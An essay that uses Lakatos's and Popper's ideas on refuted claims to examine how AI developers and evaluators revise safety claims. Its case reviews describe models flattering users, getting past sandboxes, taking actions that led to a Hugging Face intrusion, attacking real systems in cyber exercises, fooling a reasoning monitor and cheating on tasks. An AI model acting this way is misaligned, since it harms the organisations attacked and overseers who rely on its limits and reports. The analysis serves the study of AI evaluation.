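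A buyer mainly needs to know where failures will not occur. Predicting where they will occur matters because it tests the explanation for them. In Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, one pupil wants a theorem whose conditions separate every solid that satisfies Euler's formula from every solid that does not. The teacher values this aim but does not require it. A buyer shouldn't require it either, because a claim that covers only some of the safe chats can still be useful.

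### What to do before the cause is known

These tests take time, and the assistant may leak more numbers while the maker runs them. Scientists can often keep a theory that has met contrary evidence without doing much harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos thought that simple versions of Popper's view made too much of the history of science look irrational, because so many scientists had kept hypotheses that they supposedly should have recognised as refuted. But those scientists were not usually selling a product to people whose private data depended on the hypothesis being true. The maker can keep investigating whether the assistant protects data, but remove that claim from its advertising and switch off the courier tool in the meantime.

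It is reasonable to narrow the claim temporarily to "chats without tools". Lakatos approves of mathematicians who first prove a theorem for convex polyhedra, then notice that the proof never used convexity and extend the theorem. It is a mistake to stop at the first safe boundary and treat it as an explanation.

Popper would also ask whether the failure is repeatable, because he held that refuting a theory takes a reproducible effect, not a few stray observations. The maker can check this by replaying the saved chat 100 times with the same version of the assistant, in a copy of the website. If the assistant leaks data in 30 of the replays, the effect is reproducible, and the maker can start changing details of the chat to find the cause. If it leaks in none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the leak rate for that chat. However, a reliable log of one leak is enough to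 refute the claim that the assistant never discloses data, because Popper's requirement is meant to protect theories from mistaken observations, and the courier did receive the neighbour's number.

### How one failure reaches other claims

The post *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes later steps of Lakatos's method, in which mathematicians look for the newly discovered condition in the proofs of other theorems and recheck results derived from the refuted conjecture. One such result, which follows from Euler's formula, was that there are only five regular solids. Schläfli's star-shaped solid, which Kepler had described in 1619, has identical regular faces and equal corners, so it threatens this result too. Mathematicians now say there are five regular *convex* solids.

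The maker's claims can be connected in the same way. Suppose it assumes that the assistant withholds private details whether or not anyone asks for them. This assumption supports claims about refund forms, emails to suppliers and summaries for staff, none of which the maker has tested. It is 90% confident in the assumption. It also thinks that a first trial of the courier form would produce a leak with probability 1% if the assumption is true and 30% if it is false. The trial produces a leak. By Bayes' rule, the maker's confidence should become:

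(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30) = 0.009 / 0.039 ≈ 23%

Every claim that depends on the assumption becomes weaker, even though the trial involved only a courier form. Suppose the claim about refund forms has a 95% chance of being true if the assumption holds and a 40% chance if it does not. Before the leak, its overall probability was about 90%. Afterwards it is:

0.23 × 95% + 0.77 × 40% ≈ 53%

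Confidence in the claims about emails and summaries should fall by a similar amount if they depend equally on the assumption. Confidence in a claim that rests on the database's access rules should not change, because that claim does not depend on the assistant's discretion.

A clean trial would have raised confidence in the assumption only from 90% to about 93%, since a clean result was likely whether or not the assumption was true. After the leak, restoring confidence to 90% would take ten independent clean trials.

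The result depends heavily on the 30% estimate. If the maker had estimated a 3% chance of a leak when the assumption is false, its confidence would have fallen only to 75%. After a leak, a maker will be tempted to choose the more comfortable number, so it should record its estimates before the trial, along with a list of the claims that depend on each assumption. Without that list, it may correct the sentence about courier forms on its website but leave the one about refund forms.

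### Narrowing and widening a domain

Physicists also revise the range over which they apply a principle. Dardashti and colleagues use "domain-generalization" for extending a principle to new domains and "domain-degeneralization" for discovering that it holds only in a smaller domain. Their example of degeneralization is Newton's mechanics, whose principles physicists once thought held at every scale.

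The Pauli exclusion principle began as a rule about how electrons fill the energy levels of an atom, which physicists used to explain the light that atoms emit. They later extended it to atomic nuclei, solids and the particles inside protons. They also found that it follows from a more general theorem relating a particle's spin to how groups of such particles behave. Physicists therefore had both successful results in the new domains and a reason to expect them.

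Supporters can also keep a principle by accepting larger errors. Under the naturalness principle in particle physics, roughly, a theory should not need its constants to be delicately balanced against one another. An early measure of this fine-tuning, from 1988, set the acceptable limit at 10. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider did not find the new particles that the principle led physicists to expect. Dardashti and colleagues report that physicists have repeatedly raised the limit, and that one 2023 paper permits values up to a million. Some physicists now use such measures to compare theories rather than to rule them out.

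The maker would be doing something similar if it raised its tolerated disclosure rate from 0.1% to 1% after a bad month. The claim would cover the same chats but allow ten times as many disclosures. A buyer who looked only at the list of conditions would miss the change.

To widen a claim again, the maker needs tests that the assistant could fail, run in the conditions it wants to add. Suppose results from the previously untested situations support the explanation that the assistant only declines requests. The maker then runs 600 representative chats in which someone asks for another customer's details through a tool, and finds no leaks. It can extend the claim to such requests, with a limit of 0.5% on the leak rate, and can explain why they are safe, but it can't extend the claim to details that nobody has requested. Six months without a leak would not support a wider claim either if the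 courier tool had been off the whole time.

Better explanations also widened the domain of Euler's formula. Adrien-Marie Legendre's proof works for convex solids and a few that are nearly convex. Joseph Gergonne's covers any solid with simple faces whose whole interior is visible through one of them. Cauchy's also covers solids so badly dented that no single face gives a view of the whole interior. Each new proof depended less on the solid's exact shape but still required its surface to stretch flat, so the hollow cube and the picture frame remained excluded.

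### Failures inside and outside the claim

The maker's response should also depend on whether the failure falls inside the claimed domain. Suppose the maker has replaced its slogan with the precise claim that version 3.2 discloses data in at most 0.1% of its answers in short English chats, excluding chats with people who set out to obtain someone else's details.

The claim covers short English chats with ordinary customers, and one disclosure in 1,000 such answers is compatible with it. If a monthly review of 1,000 answers finds six disclosures, the claim lapses under its own terms, and the maker has to look for the assumption that failed. The maker cannot keep the claim by pointing out that all six customers were unusually talkative, unless it had excluded talkative customers beforehand or can show in new tests that talkativeness causes the disclosures.

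If a fraudster obtains an address, the failure falls outside the domain and does not contradict the claim. The maker should still move fraudsters from the list of untested conditions to the list of known failures, and ask how the fraudster succeeded. If he asked for a delivery to "the usual neighbour" and read the address in the confirmation, an honest customer could do the same by accident. The failure would then weaken an assumption behind the claim, so confidence in the claim should fall even though its wording excludes fraudsters.

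When the maker installs version 3.3, the claim about 3.2 ends without being refuted. The maker can therefore easily avoid criticism by answering every failure with an announcement that it has already updated the assistant. The update may well be best for customers, but if a failure has refuted a claim, the maker should keep that on record and test the new version before making a new claim. Otherwise a buyer comparing suppliers cannot find out how often this maker's claims have failed.

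### Claims that become true and empty

If the maker narrows its claim after every failure, the claim may end up true but almost empty. One of Lakatos's pupils sees the same problem in mathematics, where each new condition makes a theorem more certain but limits it to fewer solids. Another complains that the theorems will become endlessly long and clumsy. Lakatos notes that the 1962 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* took 45 lines to define an ordinary polyhedron.

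The final step of Cauchy's proof originally let the class remove the triangles in any order. This fails for every polyhedron except the tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, because taking a triangle from the middle of the network removes a face but no edges. If the class had made that step a condition of the theorem, the theorem would have covered only the tetrahedron, whose corners, edges and faces anyone can count without a proof. Instead, the teacher changed the step so that the class removed triangles only from the boundary. That version needed further repair, because some orders of removal split the network in two, but the theorem kept its wider domain.

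The maker can often do the same. Website chats certainly don't resemble test chats in every respect, and making that resemblance a condition would limit the claim to copies of the test chats. It may be enough to assume that the two are alike in whether someone asks for the details, and the claim would then cover many more chats.

If the maker publishes the share of real chats that each revised claim covers, buyers can see how much the claim has narrowed. If every revision excludes a tenth of the chats still covered, ten revisions leave only about 35% of the original chats. Buyers should also check where each new failure occurred. If failures keep occurring in conditions that the latest revision had declared safe, the maker probably does not know what the behaviour depends on, and the claim deserves little trust even for the chats it still covers.

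Sometimes there may be no simple condition to find. The assistant might withhold details in one courier form and disclose them in another for reasons nobody can identify. The accurate claim would then be almost empty, which would give the shop reason not to rely on the assistant's discretion. The shop could still use the assistant if the database limited it to the account of the customer it was serving.

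## Cases in which developers and evaluators revised their claims

Since 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and several independent evaluators have revised claims after a model behaved in ways their tests had missed, or after they found faults in the tests. In some revisions, they identified the assumption that had failed, which tells a developer what else to recheck. Anthropic did this most fully in its account of its 2026 security incidents. In other revisions, they mainly added a test or a safeguard for the failure that had just occurred.

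### A property the release tests did not track

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later OpenAI began withdrawing it because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the update had passed. Fixed sets of questions covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experts tried the model by hand, and a small number of users received it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The behavioural results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some experts thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI went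 ahead because of the users' response. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

The A/B result may have been accurate, but OpenAI mistakenly treated users' approval as evidence that the update was good for them. People often approve of being agreed with. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were among the measures in the A/B test. The test therefore partly measured what the training had encouraged, and a larger test would probably have produced the same misleading result more precisely.

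OpenAI gave two explanations within days. In the first, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* listed remedies that included training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the second, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial separately but may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The second explanation is more useful because it identifies an assumption that applies to every later update: that changes which help separately will also help together. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment testing the changes together.

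OpenAI also changed its release process in two ways. It added tests for sycophancy, which would not detect the next property that nobody had thought to track. More broadly, it said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability based on qualitative signals, even if the A/B results were good. That rule could have stopped the April update even without a test for sycophancy.

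### Longer tasks

OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model in 2026 because of its failures. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a sandbox restriction, but OpenAI reported that this one often kept trying. In one case, employees had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for public submissions. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and found a way past the sandbox after about an hour. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

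Persistence can make a model much more likely to escape a sandbox. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. A model that stops after five attempts gets out about 5% of the time, while one that makes 300 attempts gets out about 95% of the time. Testers who had watched only the first model would have thought the same sandbox much safer for the second than it was.

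OpenAI also identified an assumption behind its controls, which was that actions could be checked one at a time. In another case, the model got round a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI's new monitor therefore reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. OpenAI also found a possible cause of the failures. Its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. If this explanation is right, failures should occur late in long runs and violate instructions given early on. But OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the failures forgetting accounts for.

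OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One of these was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out. Replaying known failures is a reasonable basis for restoring limited access, as OpenAI did, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of failure.

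OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face. The two statements are compatible because the first covered internal use of one model under the new monitoring and the second concerned cybersecurity evaluations. But the incident showed that the first statement could not be extended to OpenAI's models in general.

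### From security failure to alignment failure

OpenAI's first announcement called the events at Hugging Face a security incident. By 26 August, OpenAI had also written in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" while operating under reduced safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

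Better isolation would be a sufficient remedy if the isolation alone had been at fault, but if the models also tend to go beyond their tasks, they could cause harm wherever they have access to something valuable. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accordingly sets out changes to training and alignment audits as well as to network security and monitoring. Still, "a failure of alignment" is a broad diagnosis that gives developers little help in predicting the next case, because it does not identify the conditions under which a model will exceed its task.

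OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings that models were breaking out of their test environments, behaviour that had emerged more than two months before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Each warning was a counterexample to the assumption that the environments would contain the models, so the first should have lowered confidence in every evaluation that relied on that assumption.

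OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the models' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report therefore covers the week of the attack in detail but not the preceding two months, when the behaviour developed.

### Anthropic's three accounts

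After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All three occurred during exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

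Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the systems it found were part of a simulation, and Anthropic took this as an accurate account of what Claude believed. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems. The models may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

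In September Anthropic withdrew the July interpretation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its new explanation drew on the same records of the three incidents, but Anthropic had now tested the explanation by rerunning the models from chosen points in those records with some of the evidence altered.

Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and clearer evidence that they were real mostly did not stop it. Such evidence should have stopped it if it had attacked only because it thought the systems were simulated. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of evidence without the preceding record. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the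 system was real than the original had been during the incident. Both results support the view that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing. Analysis of its internal activity also supported this view, but Anthropic considers that evidence weak.

Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour needed a different explanation, because the model had recognised that its target was a real company. When researchers questioned it at various points in the record, it said that the company was real 89% of the time, but also that it had authorisation 75% of the time. Anthropic then added evidence that the company was real and, separately, evidence that access was forbidden.

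| Addition to the record | Only read data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to bypass access controls | Left the target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 31.3% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 77.1% |
| A firm instruction from the operator not to access it | 0% | 0% | 100% |

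Evidence about permission made a large difference, but evidence that the company was real made almost none. The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns in each row, in which case the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% for the last row at those points in the record. The experiment covers only one model and one incident, but it is a good example of a revised claim that specifies where the behaviour should stop. It also supports Anthropic's earlier recommendation, made in August, that outside evaluators write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access").

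Later reruns also weakened a more reassuring part of the July account. The most recent of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic had described the pattern as consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that it would need more tests to be confident. When Anthropic reran that model from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time. The original run showed that the model could stop, but it was very weak evidence of how often it would.

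Anthropic also revised its count of incidents. Its first search had missed a set of records with internet access, and in August it found a fourth incident there, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The incident had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no other case of similar severity. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already criticised Anthropic for taking about three months to detect the earliest incident, then thought to date from April.

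### What Anthropic's release tests had missed

Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. It identified a specific gap in its testing, which had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added such exercises to its release tests, along with ordinary software tasks that a model cannot finish without leaving its sandbox, and a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The table shows how often three models took a severely harmful action in the cybersecurity exercises, tried to leave the sandbox in the software tasks, and attacked the company in the simulation.

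| Simulated test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Software task blocked by a sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Hugging Face attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newer models did better, but the rates are hard to interpret. In the cybersecurity exercise, an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in real use. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake, so the test cannot show how often a newer model would wrongly conclude this on the real internet. Anthropic is also cautious about ranking models by these tests. It describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all of them, although its chart shows that the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often,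 in 70% of runs.

Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The sandbox results are some evidence against this, since those tasks involved software engineering, data and server management rather than attacks. However, the tasks were designed to be impossible, unlike most ordinary ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 provides some support for the claim. During monitored internal use, Opus 5 tried to get round restrictions or reach a service illegitimately in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, which Anthropic called comparable to Mythos 5's rate. Yet the two models behaved very differently in the cybersecurity exercise, so their similar record in ordinary work did not show how they would differ on a task they could not complete by permitted means.

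A safeguard had failed for the same reason as Anthropic's July account. An automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing it would not work in every case, because the monitor detected the internal research model's problem only from what that model had written about the harm it had done. Anthropic is running an additional monitor with instructions aimed at incidents like these while it works on a more reliable one.

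The search for a cause in training was less conclusive. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on some tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. The difference could still have been real, and the tests were not sensitive enough to rule out an important one. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

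Another experiment concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards during training without doing the task as intended. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that allowed this. This version carried out the simulated Hugging Face attack in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's production models did. The experiment is strong evidence that such training can produce the behaviour, but it does not establish that it did so in Mythos 5. Biased reasoning did not become more common as Mythos 5's training progressed, and Anthropic says it has not found a single root cause.

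### Ratings of overall risk

Developers also make broader claims by giving a model an overall risk rating. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In the system card for Opus 5, dated 24 July, it rated overall alignment risk as "very low". thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the fuller wording, which adds that the risk was higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview.

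Anthropic based its rating for Opus 5 partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, whose risk it had already judged to be very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall, showed no new worrying alignment properties and did not seem better at acting covertly in ways that would weaken the earlier judgement. This is a reasonable way to assess a similar model, but any error in the rating for Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5. Anthropic's search identified the first three security incidents, one of which involved Mythos 5, on the card's date, so the later analysis of these incidents could not have informed the rating.

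On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report covering its models together. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI systems. It then rated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as "low".

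The labels in the two system cards do not by themselves establish that Opus 5.5 was riskier than Opus 5, because Anthropic had raised its general estimate in between. A developer could avoid this ambiguity by rating the previous model again whenever it changes its estimate. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a related criticism of an earlier "very low" rating. It argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions were more confident than its methods justified, not that Opus 4.8 was unsafe. Greater uncertainty can justify raising a rating even if nobody has found a new danger, but a verbal label cannot show how much of a change comes from uncertainty and how much from newly found dangers.

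In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report on a *Wall Street Journal* article. This does not contradict the 0% rate of going beyond scope that OpenAI had reported for GPT-6 Astra, because that result concerned a different model and one set of tasks. Since OpenAI found the problem before release, it did not have to withdraw a published rating or a claim to customers.

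### When the instrument reaches its limit

Evaluators sometimes revise a claim after learning something about the test. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would take, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. In May 2026 it said that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a time horizon requires tasks long enough for the model to fail often. If the model still succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on extending a curve beyond the data.

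METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, so the scoring rule matters more than most differences between models. The two higher values are also well above METR's own limit of 16 hours.

No scoring rule is right for every purpose. Counting a cheating run as a failure suits an employer who wants to know whether the model will do the work as instructed, but it may underestimate what the model could have done honestly. Counting it as a success may credit the model with a skill it did not use. METR published all three time horizon values instead of one, so readers can see that the result depends on an assumption about what the test measures.

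OpenAI stopped supporting SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model could solve all 500 problems correctly and still lose up to 16 percentage points. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which could raise their scores but may not cancel out the effect of the faulty tests.

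This revision identified two failed assumptions, that the tests accept correct solutions and that the problems are new to the model. Older scores are still accurate records of how many tests the models passed, but they are poor evidence of differences in coding ability between leading models. OpenAI later also withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark. Evaluators still need to check the same assumptions when they replace a faulty benchmark.

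ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, each with the scaffold that produced it. It therefore did not have to withdraw either score, but it gave up the assumption that one score could describe the model by itself.
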